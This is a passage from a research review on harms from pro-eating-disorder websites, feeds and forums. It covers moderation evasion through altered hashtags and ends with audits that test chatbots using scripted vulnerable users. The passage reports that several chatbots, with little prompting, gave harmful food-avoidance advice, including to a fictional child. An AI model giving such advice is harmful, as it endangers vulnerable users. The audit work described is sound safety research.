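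In the other study, Strickland and colleagues followed 252 women students for nine weeks. Those with more disordered eating at the start engaged more with restrictive dieting content later, and both increased over time. The analysis did not separate differences between women from changes within each woman, so the pattern could partly reflect differences like the one between Ruth and Ellen. If the result is right, though, illness leads people to the content, and surveys would show a correlation even if the content had no effect.

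Forum members have received even less attention. *Detrimental Effects of Online Pro–Eating Disorder Communities on Weight Loss* (Feldhege, 2021) studied a Reddit community where members could display their height, current weight and desired weight beside their usernames. It used figures that 1,170 members gave at different times over 15 months. On average, their reported weight fell, even among those already very underweight, and the most active members lost the most. Their average desired weight also fell.

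The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show what would have happened to these people without the forum. Feldhege acknowledges that an observational study cannot establish cause, yet also says the results demonstrate detrimental effects. People may join such a forum because they are already losing weight. Members who have lost weight may also be more eager to update their figures than those who have gained it. The study had to leave out 4,101 of the 5,372 members who displayed this information because they gave only one set of figures, so their change in weight is unknown.

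The link between activity and weight loss is the study's best evidence that the forum itself mattered. Feldhege's model predicted that the least active members would gain weight, so they form a rough comparison group. But Feldhege notes that more active members of ordinary weight-loss communities also lose more weight. Someone who badly wants to lose weight will probably post more and eat less, whatever the other members write.

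### A week of questions by phone

In *Fitspiration, Thinspiration, Body Positivity, and Body Neutrality Contents on Image‐Based Social Media*, Schönhals, Lalk and Vocks (2026) questioned 143 women in daily life. Of these, 62 reported having anorexia or bulimia, nearly all with a professional diagnosis, and 81 had no eating disorder.

For seven days, each woman filled in a short phone questionnaire immediately after using social media. She reported whether she had seen thinspiration or certain other kinds of content, how happy and sad she was, and how she felt about her body and herself. The phone also prompted her four times a day to answer the questions about mood, body image and self-esteem, and every evening to report whether she had restricted her eating.

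After seeing thinspiration, women rated their sadness about 7 points higher on a 100-point scale and their body dissatisfaction about 6 points higher. They were also less happy, appreciated their bodies less and had lower self-esteem. Effect sizes ranged from 0.15 for self-esteem to 0.32 for sadness. Posts about fitness and toned bodies, known as fitspiration, had smaller effects and no significant link with sadness or self-esteem.

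Restricted eating did not differ significantly between days with more thinspiration and days with less. The estimate was 0.07, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.22, which rules out a medium effect on the same day but not a small one. Schönhals and colleagues also mention earlier research in which women without eating disorders reported stronger urges towards disordered eating after seeing such content. Both findings may be true, since people do not act on every urge.

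The women with eating disorders reacted much like the others, except that their self-esteem fell more after thinspiration. The study may have been too small to detect other differences. Even if each exposure does the same harm to both groups, the total harm could be larger for women with eating disorders, because they saw thinspiration in 32% of their sessions, compared with 13% for the others.

Questioning each woman repeatedly lets researchers compare her with herself. They test whether she felt worse than her own average after sessions with thinspiration. Her diagnosis, upbringing and years of illness stay the same all week, so they cannot explain why she felt worse on one day than another. A survey that questions everyone only once cannot rule out these explanations.

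The method cannot show which came first, the content or the mood, because the women reported both after the session. A woman who already feels low may search for thinspiration, look at it for longer, or be quicker to label a photograph as thinspiration. Something else, such as an argument with her mother, could also cause both the search and the low mood. Researchers can solve this problem by randomly choosing which images to send to people's phones. Schönhals and colleagues cite one such experiment, by Krug and colleagues, which found no effect of fitspiration on disordered eating.

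Repeated questioning can also miss harm that builds up slowly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that years of thinspiration have raised a woman's body dissatisfaction from 40 to 70 on a 100-point scale, and that it now stays at 70 whatever she sees. The analysis compares each rating with her average for the week, which is also 70, so it finds no effect. A week is also too short for most eating disorders to develop or get noticeably worse. The study therefore provides good evidence about the minutes after somebody sees thinspiration, but little evidence about the course of the illness.

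### What the baseline lacks

The evidence supports a fairly modest baseline. A short exposure to pro-eating-disorder content usually makes young women feel worse about their bodies for a while, by between 0.15 and 0.4 standard deviations. It may also lead some of them to eat less. Nobody has established how much repeated exposure helps cause eating disorders or prolongs existing ones.

Even the short-term figures may not apply to someone like Nora, who already has disordered eating and reads a forum every evening. Jett and colleagues chose women with no history of an eating disorder, and Blackburn and Hogg removed a participant who disclosed one. People who are already ill might react more strongly, as the research on idealised images suggests, but they may also benefit from the content in ways that healthy students do not. *Pro Eating Disorder Communities on Social Networking Sites* notes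 that people with active eating disorders can feel better understood when they take part, especially if they seek emotional support from other members.

The few clinical studies do not resolve this. Griffiths and colleagues describe a survey of 78 children and adolescents with eating disorders, 59% of whom said TikTok had reduced their self-esteem. These patients' reports deserve to be taken seriously, but they were judging the whole app and could not know how they would have felt without it.

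Follow-up is also short. Jett and colleagues report a three-week follow-up, which is exceptional among experiments with this content. Most researchers measured outcomes only on the day of exposure. Feldhege considers long randomised trials of harmful communities infeasible. Without long studies, researchers cannot tell whether a small drop in body satisfaction fades by the next morning or accumulates over days of repeated exposure.

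The effect of the amount of exposure, or dose, is also unknown. None of the three experiments compared different lengths of exposure to the same material. Exposure lasted eight minutes on TikTok, 25 minutes on a mock site and 90 minutes on real sites, but the experiments also differed in content, outcomes and decade, so comparing them can't show whether longer exposure does more harm. Blackburn and Hogg suspect that ordinary daily use has a much greater effect than their video did. This is plausible, though people might also get used to the content. In their data, women who spent more time on TikTok had somewhat higher scores for disordered eating, but the differences were not statistically significant.

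Schönhals and colleagues recorded whether a woman had seen thinspiration in a session but not how much. A better method, suggested by Kruger and colleagues, is to ask people to download their viewing histories from the app and share them with researchers, who could combine the histories with questions by phone. Researchers would then have a list of videos instead of someone's rough memory of what they saw.

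The most serious gap for a comparison with chatbots is probably the lack of evidence on active membership. A chatbot replies to the user, and the closest equivalent in community content is a forum where other members reply. The experiments mostly measured the effects of reading or watching. The mock site had a chat board, but a 25-minute visit is too short for someone to become a member, make friends or come back for replies. Bardone-Cone and Cass themselves proposed testing whether chat and dieting advice do more harm than images alone. Feldhege's study covers people who posted, but it lacks a comparison group and leaves out those who only read.

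These studies include almost no men. The three experiments and the phone study recruited only women, and about 5% of the forum members in Feldhege's study identified themselves as male. According to Griffiths and colleagues, slightly more than half of TikTok's users are men. Researchers should not apply a baseline from these studies to men without new evidence, especially because men who worry about their bodies may want to be more muscular rather than thinner.

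### Why the effect of a chatbot minus the effect of a website is not added harm

Suppose a future trial finds that a tailored chatbot raises body dissatisfaction by 0.5 standard deviations compared with a chatbot that talks about gardening. Subtracting the pooled figure of 0.41 for websites would not show that the tailored chatbot is worse by 0.09, because the two effects are measured from different starting points.

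Let C be average body dissatisfaction after using the tailored chatbot and G the average after the gardening chatbot. Let P be the average after a pro-anorexia site and H the average after a home décor site. The difference of interest is C − P, but subtracting one published effect from the other gives

(C − G) − (P − H) = (C − P) − (G − H)

The result equals C − P only if G equals H, that is, if the gardening chatbot and the home décor site leave people equally dissatisfied. Suppose C is 55, G is 48, P is 57 and H is 52 on a 100-point scale. People who used the chatbot then end up 2 points less dissatisfied than those who saw the pro-anorexia site. But the chatbot's effect is 7 points and the website's is 5, so subtracting the effects makes the chatbot look 2 points worse. This happens because the gardening chatbot left people 4 points less dissatisfied than the home décor site did.

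Comparison material can itself affect the people who see it, which changes how harmful the other content appears. In Bardone-Cone and Cass's experiment, women who saw the fashion site thought about their appearance more than those who saw the home décor site, so the apparent effect of the pro-anorexia site depends on which of the two it is compared with. The neutral videos in Blackburn and Hogg's experiment lowered body satisfaction. In *Food and mood*, an experiment with social media profiles, negative mood barely changed among women who saw a "clean eating" profile but fell among those who saw a general food profile, so the groups differed only because the comparison profile improved mood.

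Effect sizes also depend on how much participants' scores vary. A difference of 3 points on a questionnaire is a d of 0.3 if the standard deviation is 10, but 0.5 if the standard deviation is 6. A trial among students with similar symptoms can therefore produce a larger d than a trial among a more mixed group, even if the content shifted everyone's score by the same number of points. The studies also used different questionnaires and lengths of exposure, and converting the results to standard deviations does not remove those differences.

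Even a correct value for C − P would apply only to people who substitute, like Nora, and not to the other four groups in the sum for added harm.

The existing figures still help researchers plan a study of added harm and check its results. For example, if a trial found that one chatbot conversation raised body dissatisfaction by two standard deviations, that would be about five times the pooled estimate for pro-eating-disorder websites, and the first thing to look for would be a measurement error.

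## Setting the baseline: who reaches the content and what moderation changed

The harm that community content does across a population depends on how many people see it and how often. A forum with six members adds almost nothing to the baseline, however extreme its posts, while a milder video that reaches most 13-year-olds may add a lot.

Saying that the content was "already available" before chatbots is therefore too vague, because people differ in whether they see it. Nora has her forum bookmarked and reads it every evening. A classmate could find the same forum in a few minutes but has never thought to look. Another student gets extreme dieting videos in her feed every day without searching for anything. A chatbot that encouraged disordered eating would affect each of them differently. If the content already reaches more people, fewer remain who could first encounter it through a chatbot.

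### What patients and site users reported

Wilson, Peebles and colleagues (*Surfing for Thinness*, 2006) surveyed the families of patients aged 10 to 22 treated at Stanford University's children's hospital. According to CBS News' *Eating Disorder Sites*, the researchers sent questionnaires to about 700 patients and 700 parents, but only 76 patients and 106 parents completed them. Of the 76 patients, 27 (35.5%) had visited a pro-eating-disorder site, 41% had visited a recovery site and nearly half had visited neither.

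Of the patients who had visited pro-eating-disorder sites, 96% said they had learned new harmful techniques there. Of those who had visited recovery sites, 46% said the same about those sites, which often have forums where patients can swap this information.

The 35.5% figure is uncertain. With 76 respondents, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 46%, and that accounts only for chance, not for the roughly nine in ten patients who did not reply. Depending on how many of them had ever visited such a site, the true figure could be anywhere from about 4% to 93%. Neither extreme is likely, but 20% or 55% would not be surprising. Parents' answers could not replace the missing ones, since more than half of the parents who replied didn't know whether their child had visited these sites.

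Peebles and colleagues recruited respondents for their larger 2006 survey only through pro-eating-disorder sites, so the results describe what adult visitors did but not what share of the population visited. Respondents averaged 10.5 hours a week on these sites, and heavy users averaged about 16. Those who used recovery sites spent an average of 2.3 hours a week there. A third of respondents had first learned of pro-eating-disorder sites by chance and a quarter by reading about them, so many had not set out to find them.

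The survey also shows what people might lose by leaving the pro-eating-disorder sites. Sixty-one percent said they had "completely" or "very much" found a community of people like themselves there, while 19% of recovery site users said the same of recovery sites. Three in five felt very or extremely supported by the pro-eating-disorder sites, compared with 16% for recovery sites. But 55% said visiting pro-eating-disorder sites had changed their eating habits. People who had recovered, or had left because they disliked the sites, were unlikely to see the link to the questionnaire, so the survey may overstate how supportive people who tried the sites generally found them.

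The same person can come across pro-eating-disorder content by chance at first and search for it later, as the illness develops. *The Association of Social Media Use and Eating Behaviour* reports interviews with seven Belgian girls aged 15 to 17 with anorexia. Some had come across triggering content before their diagnosis and thought it might have contributed to the illness. Later they searched for it, and the platforms' algorithms then showed them more. Seven interviews cannot establish how common this is, but they suggest that a survey should ask how people first came across the content as well as how they find it now.

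In a study included in the review by Mento and colleagues, teenagers who sought new sensations, or were less inhibited online, were more likely to have seen pro-eating-disorder sites. These teenagers might also be quicker to try a chatbot, which would confound a simple comparison of chatbot users with other teenagers.

### What the sites contained

Older pro-eating-disorder sites were easy to reach. *E-Ana and e-Mia* (Borzekowski, Schenk and colleagues, 2010) examined 180 active sites and found that 91% were open to the public and 79% had interactive features. It also found that 85% contained thinspiration and 83% gave overt suggestions on how to engage in eating-disordered behaviour.

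Yet 38% of the sites also had recovery information or links, and few focused on eating disorders as a lifestyle choice. Digitale (2010) reported in an article for Stanford's medical school that most of the sites recognised eating disorders as a disease. A visitor could find encouragement to stay ill and a link to treatment on the same site. Researchers who treat the baseline as pure encouragement will overstate how harmful it was.

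Content also varied by type of platform. *Pro Eating Disorder Communities on Social Networking Sites* describes groups on two social networks that mainly offered social contact and lacked much of the material typical of pro-eating-disorder websites.

How much pro-eating-disorder content researchers find depends on how they define it. *Tied In on TikTok* (2026) sorts videos into pro-eating-disorder content, personal experiences of eating disorders, and recovery. The first category includes videos about dieting and guilt over food as well as thinspiration. Counting only explicit encouragement would give a lower total from the same videos. The broader definition may be closer to what users see, since interviewees with eating disorders described a lot of dieting advice and body transformation videos that other viewers would consider normal.

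A content analysis cannot measure how often people see the material, because it counts a site with ten readers the same as one with ten thousand. Researchers need records of what individual users saw to measure that.

### What feeds deliver to vulnerable users

The best such records come from users who share their viewing histories. *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered over one month to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 healthy people. According to *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*, a summary of the results, the people with eating disorders received 146% more videos about appearance, 335% more about dieting and 142% more about exercise.

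The gap was far wider for videos that resembled pro-anorexia content. People with eating disorders received about 44 times as many of these as the healthy group did. The ratio is that large partly because healthy users rarely saw such videos, so a baseline should also include the number of videos per week.

Griffiths and colleagues note in their review of research on TikTok that people with and without eating disorders spent about the same amount of time on the app, but those with eating disorders received many more dieting videos. Hours of use are therefore a poor measure of exposure to these videos. People with eating disorders were only slightly more likely to "like" them, so the app may have responded to how long they watched. If so, a user can change what the app shows her without pressing anything.

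The data cannot show how much of the difference came from the app and how much from its users, who may have lingered on such videos because they were ill. That distinction matters less for the baseline than it does when a court or regulator assigns blame, because the baseline should include everything people would have seen without a chatbot, whatever the reason.

Reuters' *Exclusive-Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) describes an internal document on research by Meta, Instagram's owner, into what teenagers see on the platform. Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year and then examined a sample of the posts they saw over three months. For the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, "eating disorder adjacent" posts made up 10.5% of what they saw, compared with 3.3% for the others, according to the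 Taiwanese news site cnyes.

For a teenager who looks at 200 posts a day (an invented number), those percentages mean 21 posts rather than about 7. But "adjacent" covers posts that prominently display certain body parts or judge body types, as well as posts about disordered eating, and Instagram's rules allow them. So the share that encourages eating disorders must be smaller. Meta's researchers also warned that the result was only a correlation and that some of the teenagers might have searched for such posts.

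Figures for X are older, and they count posts instead of views. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* collected 2.6 million posts by 557,000 users of the platform, then called Twitter, between October 2022 and March 2023. Its search terms included diets and body positivity, so the total is not a count of pro-eating-disorder posts. It also cites a study that found a 500% rise in posts mentioning self-harm between October 2021 and August 2022. Neither number can be used to calculate the share of users who saw pro-eating-disorder content.

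### Audits with test accounts

Researchers can also audit a feed by setting up test accounts and recording what the platform recommends. Because they control how each account behaves, they can find out which behaviors change the recommendations.

In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) ran 30 new TikTok accounts for a week in January 2026. On the first day, half searched for phrases expressing distress and half for phrases asking for help. After that, software scrolled through 40 videos a day on each account. Some accounts watched mental health videos for longer than other videos, some skipped them, and some watched every video for about the same time.

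Mental health videos grew to about 45% of the feed on accounts that watched them for longer, compared with 11–13% on accounts that skipped them and 16–20% on accounts that treated every video alike. The wording of the first search had little effect on these shares. Among accounts that watched for longer, those whose first search asked for help got more supportive videos than those whose first search expressed distress, but they still got some potentially harmful ones.

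The audit covered mental health in general, and the software that labelled videos as harmful was only moderately accurate. If TikTok treats eating disorders similarly, someone who searches for help with recovery and watches the results closely may also get videos that encourage the illness. Griffiths and colleagues reviewed interviews in which young people similarly said that recovery videos sometimes led to more harmful ones.

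The newest audit covers boys, whom the experiments on pro-eating-disorder content left out. *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos* (Faisal, 2026) describes how a campaign group set up six accounts as 13-year-old boys in the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland. "Looksmaxxing" is the pursuit of better looks, sometimes by dangerous means. The group paused on and liked videos about appearance, fitness and muscle building, and recorded 6,781 recommended posts over two hours of scrolling.

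*Protect Kids from Online Harm*, a summary by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Harm, reports that by the second hour, one in four posts TikTok recommended broke the platform's own rules. These posts included extreme diets, self-harm and dangerous ways of changing the body, so fewer than a quarter of recommended posts encouraged disordered eating.

During the two-hour test, each account received about 1,130 posts on average. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) cites research in which the median TikTok user watched about 90 videos a day, so the test equalled more than 12 days of ordinary viewing. A real boy would probably also watch football or comedy, which would give the app other interests to base its recommendations on. The audit shows that TikTok can quickly send a boy such content if he shows interest, but not how many boys receive it.

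Registering as a child seems to offer little protection from harmful content. *Towards an Automated Framework* cites an audit of TikTok, YouTube and Instagram in which accounts registered to 13-year-olds were shown harmful content sooner and more often than accounts of older users. Jamie and colleagues cite an audit of TikTok alone that found nearly the same rates for accounts under and over 18.

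Instagram has special accounts for teenagers that restrict sensitive posts by default. The campaign group Accountable Tech tested five of them and reports in *Scary Feeds* that four were recommended content about body image and disordered eating within two weeks. The restrictions clearly let some of this content through, but the result doesn't show how much, because an account that received one such post would count the same as an account that received hundreds.

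### What changed when platforms restricted the content

Platforms have tried to make pro-eating-disorder content harder to find by blocking searches, showing warnings, and removing posts or whole forums. Each measure should add some effort, but how much depends on whether users know another way to reach the content.

Instagram blocked searches for some pro-eating-disorder hashtags and put a warning on others. Chancellor and colleagues studied the aftermath in *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities* (2016). *Characterizing Online Community Practices with Orthographic Variation* (2017), which uses the same data, explains how they collected the posts. They began in late 2014 with nine related hashtags that Instagram had not blocked, gathered posts for 30 days, and identified the 222 most popular hashtags linked to pro-eating-disorder behaviour.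 They then collected millions of posts dating back to January 2011, excluding those with recovery hashtags.

Users responded to the restrictions by altering the spelling of restricted hashtags, in increasingly elaborate ways over time. Groups that used the altered hashtags showed 15–30% more participation and support for pro-eating-disorder content. Their posts also contained more references to self-harm. According to the 2017 paper, newcomers adopted some of the most heavily altered spellings, so these do not seem to have kept out people determined to join.

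The data can't establish that the restrictions backfired. People who use coded hashtags are probably more committed than those who don't, and might have been just as active if Instagram had done nothing. The researchers also found their posts through hashtags that people were still using, so the data would not include someone who searched for a blocked hashtag, saw the warning and gave up. Restrictions are most likely to help people who respond that way.

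Closing websites can also change how the remaining ones connect. *Online Networks of Eating-Disorder Websites* (Casilli, Pailler and Tubaro, 2013) compared maps of the links between French-language sites in 2010 and 2012. Casilli and colleagues argued that censorship pushed users from one service to another and left the sites in tighter clusters that outside health information was less likely to reach. Their concern is plausible and fits the finding that many of the older sites linked to recovery material. But the web changed in other ways between 2010 and 2012, so comparing the two dates cannot isolate the effect of censorship.

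Hashtag searches miss some pro-eating-disorder content. In *Beyond the Hashtag*, Gerrard (2018) looked for such posts without searching for hashtags. She found untagged posts by users who signalled their views in other ways, and saw that platforms' recommendation systems kept circulating such content. Her study was qualitative and does not estimate how many posts had no hashtag, but it means that a fall in posts under a blocked hashtag could reflect less tagging rather than less content.

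An altered spelling doesn't prove harmful intent either. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024), a study of TikTok, the most common altered hashtag appeared 138 times, half of them alongside the ordinary recovery hashtag. People discussing recovery may disguise their words because they expect a filter to catch them too. Counting every disguised hashtag as pro-eating-disorder content would make the baseline look worse than it was.

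TikTok redirects users who search for certain terms to mental health resources. In May 2024 it also banned the promotion of disordered eating and restricted related content in the feeds of users under 18. In June 2025, under pressure from French and European officials, it blocked search results for "SkinnyTok", a label for videos that promote extreme thinness. A year later, SBS News' *Suze makes a birthday cake for her daughter each year* (2026) reported that a new generation of influencers was promoting extreme thinness to millions of people.

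The block may still have reduced exposure, but it closed only a search route and left the feed open. To measure the effect, researchers would need viewing histories from the same users before and after June 2025. TikTok's own enforcement figures are hard to interpret. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* cites a rise in reported violations of TikTok's rules on eating disorder content from 0.087% in 2023 to 3.669% in early 2024, as the company stepped up its efforts. Better detection could produce such a rise even if the number of harmful videos fell.

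Reddit went further and banned whole pro-eating-disorder forums in 2018. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* compares Reddit with TikTok and Twitter in later years. On Twitter, which had the weakest moderation of the three, four of the ten largest communities in the data promoted eating disorders, and their members mostly reposted one another. Discussions on Reddit and TikTok focused more on recovery and were more connected to other topics. The paper attributes the difference to moderation.

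Moderation probably explains some of the difference between the platforms, but the comparison has several weaknesses. The Reddit data begin in January 2019, after the ban, so they cannot show what the ban changed. The researchers studied existing Reddit forums, so they would have missed members who had moved to another platform or a private group. For TikTok, they read the captions but did not analyse the videos. The three platforms also attract different people, who might talk about eating disorders differently even under identical rules.

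The forums that remained offered some of the same emotional support. On both Reddit and Twitter, posts about eating disorders tended to express more sadness and fear than other posts, while replies contained more positive emotion. This was true even in Twitter's pro-anorexia communities, so a ban that closes one of them removes supportive replies as well as encouragement of disordered eating.

### Fewer posts and better health

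The studies of Instagram, the French sites and Reddit measured posts, links and hashtags but did not follow users' symptoms before and after a restriction, so a drop in visible posts does not show that anyone's health improved. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* acknowledges that it has no evidence that joining pro-anorexia conversations causes or worsens an eating disorder.

An invented example shows how the two can come apart. A platform closes a forum with 1,000 readers. Of these, 700 stop reading such content, and their symptom scores fall by an average of 0.1 points. Another 200 move to a similar forum and stay the same. The remaining 100 join a private group with harsher posts and no links to treatment, and their scores rise by an average of 0.7 points. The average change is then

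(700 × −0.1 + 200 × 0 + 100 × 0.7) ÷ 1,000 = 0

Anyone counting public posts would call the closure a success, although average symptoms have not changed and 100 people are considerably worse.

Post counts can also make a useful restriction look like a failure. If blocking a search keeps young newcomers away but existing members post as much as before, the number of posts hardly changes. To tell whether a restriction helped, researchers need to ask the same people about their symptoms before and after it, including those who leave the platform.

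### Recording the baseline for one place and time

Researchers should state the country, age group and date a baseline applies to. The way people reach pro-eating-disorder content differs so much between the websites of 2006 and the feeds of 2026 that a figure from one is a poor guide to the other. Researchers should also say how they defined this content and which restrictions were in force.

The template below has four entries. All the numbers in the last column are invented.

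| Entry | What to record | Invented example: girls aged 16–17 in Ireland, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Share who saw any pro-eating-disorder content in the past month, and whether they were looking for it | 30% saw some; a fifth of these had searched for it |
| Effort | What a newcomer has to do to find it on each main platform | Nothing on a video feed; two searches for an open forum |
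| Dose | Posts or minutes per week among those reached, for typical and heavy viewers | 4 videos a week for most; 60 for the heaviest tenth |
| Support | Share who exchange messages with other users, feel supported by them or see recovery content | 8% exchange messages; half of these feel supported |

Shared viewing histories are the best way to measure reach and dose, if the people who share them resemble the rest of the age group. Audits can measure effort, because a test account can start with no history. Measuring support requires a survey or interviews, because a log of messages cannot show whether someone felt less alone after reading them.

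The dose entry has to separate typical from heavy viewers because a few heavy viewers can account for most of the exposure, which an average would hide. In the invented example, 300 of every 1,000 girls see the content. The heaviest tenth, 30 girls, see 60 videos a week each, or 1,800 in total. If the other 270 see 4 each, they see 1,080 in total. So 3% of all the girls account for more than 60% of the viewing, and a study that missed those 30 would badly underestimate what girls already see without a chatbot.

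The effort needed to find this content also differs between people on the same platform. A long-standing member knows the coded hashtags and has friends who will tell her where a closed forum has moved, while a newcomer may find only a warning page. Both levels of effort are worth recording, since a chatbot might save the newcomer a long search but the member almost nothing.

Some entries will have no good source. Writing "unknown" or giving a rough range with the reasons for it is better than borrowing a number from another country or decade, because readers could easily mistake the borrowed number for a measurement. Because a platform can change its feed or rules suddenly, researchers running a trial for several months should fill in the template at the start and again at the end.

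## Comparing chatbot replies with community posts

Clinicians could compare a chatbot's reply with a forum's reply to the same question and judge which is more dangerous. Nobody with an eating disorder would have to read either reply for the study. So far, researchers have mostly rated only the chatbot replies.

To audit a chatbot, researchers send it a fixed set of messages and grade the replies. This shows how often one version of the chatbot gives a certain kind of reply to those messages, and whether the rate changes when researchers alter a detail such as the user's weight. Audits can't measure how often real users send such messages or what users do after reading the replies. The failure rate also depends heavily on the choice of messages. A chatbot might fail on 40% of questions chosen for their difficulty and 1% of everyday ones (invented figures).

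### Seven kinds of risky reply

Graders need a definition of harm before they start. An early safety benchmark from MLCommons, an AI industry consortium, treated eating disorders as a form of intentional self-harm. Winecoff and Klyman point out that this classification excluded dieting advice and negative body image, although both are well-documented risk factors for eating disorders.

Winecoff and Klyman drew up a broader list of seven categories from their 15 interviews. Winecoff sorted the interviewees' concerns into themes, refined them with Klyman, and then asked the interviewees to comment on a draft.

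| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Generalised advice on diet and health | Standard diet plans; figures for a "healthy" weight |
| Encouraging disordered behaviours | Support for dangerous ways of losing weight |
| Helping to conceal symptoms | Advice on hiding weight loss or restricted eating from family |
| Creating thinspiration | Images of idealised or emaciated bodies; admiring accounts of what someone eats in a day |
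| Reinforcing negative self-beliefs and comparisons | Agreeing with a user's distorted view of herself; rating her attractiveness |
| Promoting excessive focus on the body | Workouts for particular body parts; relaxation advice that draws attention to bodily sensations |
| Narrow or biased views of eating disorders | Implying that only thin, white young women become ill |

The first category is especially hard to grade because the right advice, such as whether to eat a doughnut for breakfast, depends on who is asking. The experts disagreed on whether weight-loss advice ever does more good than harm. Two competent clinicians could therefore grade the same reply differently, and a study with only one grader would not show that disagreement.

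The answer a parent needs to spot warning signs could also help a teenager hide them. Savannah Erwin, one of the interviewees, imagined a teenager who poses as a parent to get that answer.

The list describes problems that experts think could occur, but it does not estimate how often each one occurs or how much harm it does. It is still useful for a comparison because graders can apply it to both human posts and chatbot replies.

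### The same questions from different users

In *Safer for Whom?*, published in November 2026, Jinyuan Wang and four colleagues put 97 questions from an online eating disorder forum to three open models, Gemma, GLM and Qwen. They sent each question once on its own and 16 times with a short profile of an invented user.

Each profile gave two of three characteristics: race, gender and body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height). About 70% of the profiles also included a sign of an eating disorder, such as a statement that the user was relapsing. Each model received 17 versions of every question, for a total of 1,649 messages.

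Another model, Claude, graded the replies. In each of the seven categories, a reply earned two points for low risk, one for medium and none for high. The safety score is the reply's total as a percentage of the 14 possible points. A reply with five low ratings, one medium and one high would earn 11 points and score 79%.

Information about the user made replies safer on average, contrary to what critics of tailoring might expect. High-risk replies were about twice as common when the model saw no profile. Adding a profile raised the average safety score by six to eight points, and wording that disclosed an eating disorder raised it by 10 to 14.

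Nearly all of that benefit probably came from the disclosure. If the 70% of profiles that signalled an eating disorder gained 12 points each and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would be 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 points, slightly more than the team found. The other profiles may not have helped at all. This matters for someone like Nora, because a chatbot might store months of her questions about food without her ever saying she is ill.

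Gemma and GLM also scored about 15 points higher when the profile gave a low BMI than when it gave a high one, and Qwen scored 25 points higher. Replies were slightly safer for women than for men, and for white users than for Black or Asian users, mostly by less than five points.

The team thinks the models may be relying on a stereotype of the eating disorder patient as a thin white woman. A simpler explanation for part of the body-size gap may be that the profiles with a BMI also gave a goal BMI. A wish to lose weight is alarming in someone who is already very thin, but much ordinary health advice encourages heavier people to lose weight. Whatever the reason, a person with atypical anorexia would get the less careful answer.

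The models' replies scored worse in one category, narrow views of the illness, when the models were given a profile, and even when the user disclosed an eating disorder. These replies were more cautious about giving advice but often left the misconceptions in the question uncorrected.

All these scores depend on Claude's grading, so the team had a clinician grade the replies to 30 of the questions too. The clinician and Claude gave the same rating in 74% of 628 cases. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

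kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The team used a weighted version, in which confusing low risk with high counts as a worse error than confusing low with medium. The weighted kappa was 0.77, which researchers usually call substantial agreement. Agreement was highest on negative self-beliefs (0.82) and lowest on narrow views of eating disorders (0.54).

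Claude gave a lower risk rating than the clinician in 18% of cases and a higher one in 7%, so the published safety scores may be too generous. The clinician graded only replies to questions without a profile, so Claude's ratings of the other replies were not checked. If Claude's ratings reflect the stereotype about thin patients, they may understate the risk of replies to heavier users, in which case the true body-size gap would be wider than reported.

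### Audits with scripted users

*Food Noise & False Safety* (June 2026) used templates instead of real questions. The researchers built 11,712 prompts by joining a context to a request, either of which could be neutral or risky. A neutral context might be a wish to eat well, and a risky one might disclose anorexia or falsely claim a doctor's approval. The researchers sent the prompts to small 2024 versions of Qwen, Gemma and Llama and used software to count how often each model refused outright.

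| Context | Request | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Neutral | Risky | 0% | 2% | 16% |
| Risky | Neutral | 46% | 94% | 46% |
| Risky | Risky | 70% | 83% | 97% |

The models' replies depended much more on what users said about themselves than on what they asked for. When users gave no risky context, the models nearly always answered, even when asked for a highly restrictive diet. This fits the finding in *Safer for Whom?* that models are safer when users disclose an eating disorder than when they only hint at one.

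A clinician on the research team read 268 of the replies and judged 44.7% of them safe. Three-quarters of the prompts behind these replies had a risky context, a risky request or both, so the figure does not measure how often replies are safe in ordinary use. When only the request was risky, the clinician judged 15 of 21 replies from each model unsafe.

The refusal figures for Qwen may be too high. The clinician read 45 of its replies to prompts with a risky context and found no full refusals, although the software had counted about half or more of such replies as refusals. Either the sample was unusual or the software mistook some answers for refusals.

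The clinician rated every full refusal safe. That is reasonable as a judgement about the text, but a refusal might send Nora back to the forum, where someone will answer her. The other audit left refusals out of its safety score, though they made up only 0.04% of replies. It also used real forum posts as questions and tested newer models, so the two audits' percentages are not comparable.

For *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues (2025) wrote scripts for ten invented children aged 10 to 15 and ran each script once through ChatGPT and once through Claude. Some of the children were curious about weight or dieting, some were worried, and two showed signs of an eating disorder and wanted to lose weight secretly.

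Both chatbots discouraged drastic measures and suggested talking to trusted adults or health professionals. But they didn't ask the children for more information, and their advice on healthy living often assumed that a child should be managing her weight. Sheen and colleagues collected the 20 conversations between December 2023 and January 2024, using ChatGPT 3.5 and a version of Claude from the same period, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Because the team ran each script only once, they couldn't tell whether a chatbot would usually give the same answer.

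Newer chatbots can also give harmful information about avoiding food. Mello-Klein reports in *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* that researchers at Northeastern University needed very little prompting to get it from eight popular chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The chatbots gave such answers even to a fictional child.

Clinicians wrote the test conversations for the eating disorder part of mPACT, a set of benchmarks that mpathic (2026), an AI safety company, launched in May. Each conversation has several turns, and the users range from people with mild symptoms to people who are highly vulnerable. Human graders judge whether the model identifies the risk, assesses its severity correctly and responds appropriately. GeekWire reported that models did best on the suicide risk part of mPACT. It also quoted mpathic's chief executive, the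 psychologist Grin Lord, as saying that most people reveal their risk through subtle behaviour over time. If so, single-message tests will miss many of the people who most need a careful answer. Because mpathic works with the laboratories whose models it tests, an independent replication would be useful.

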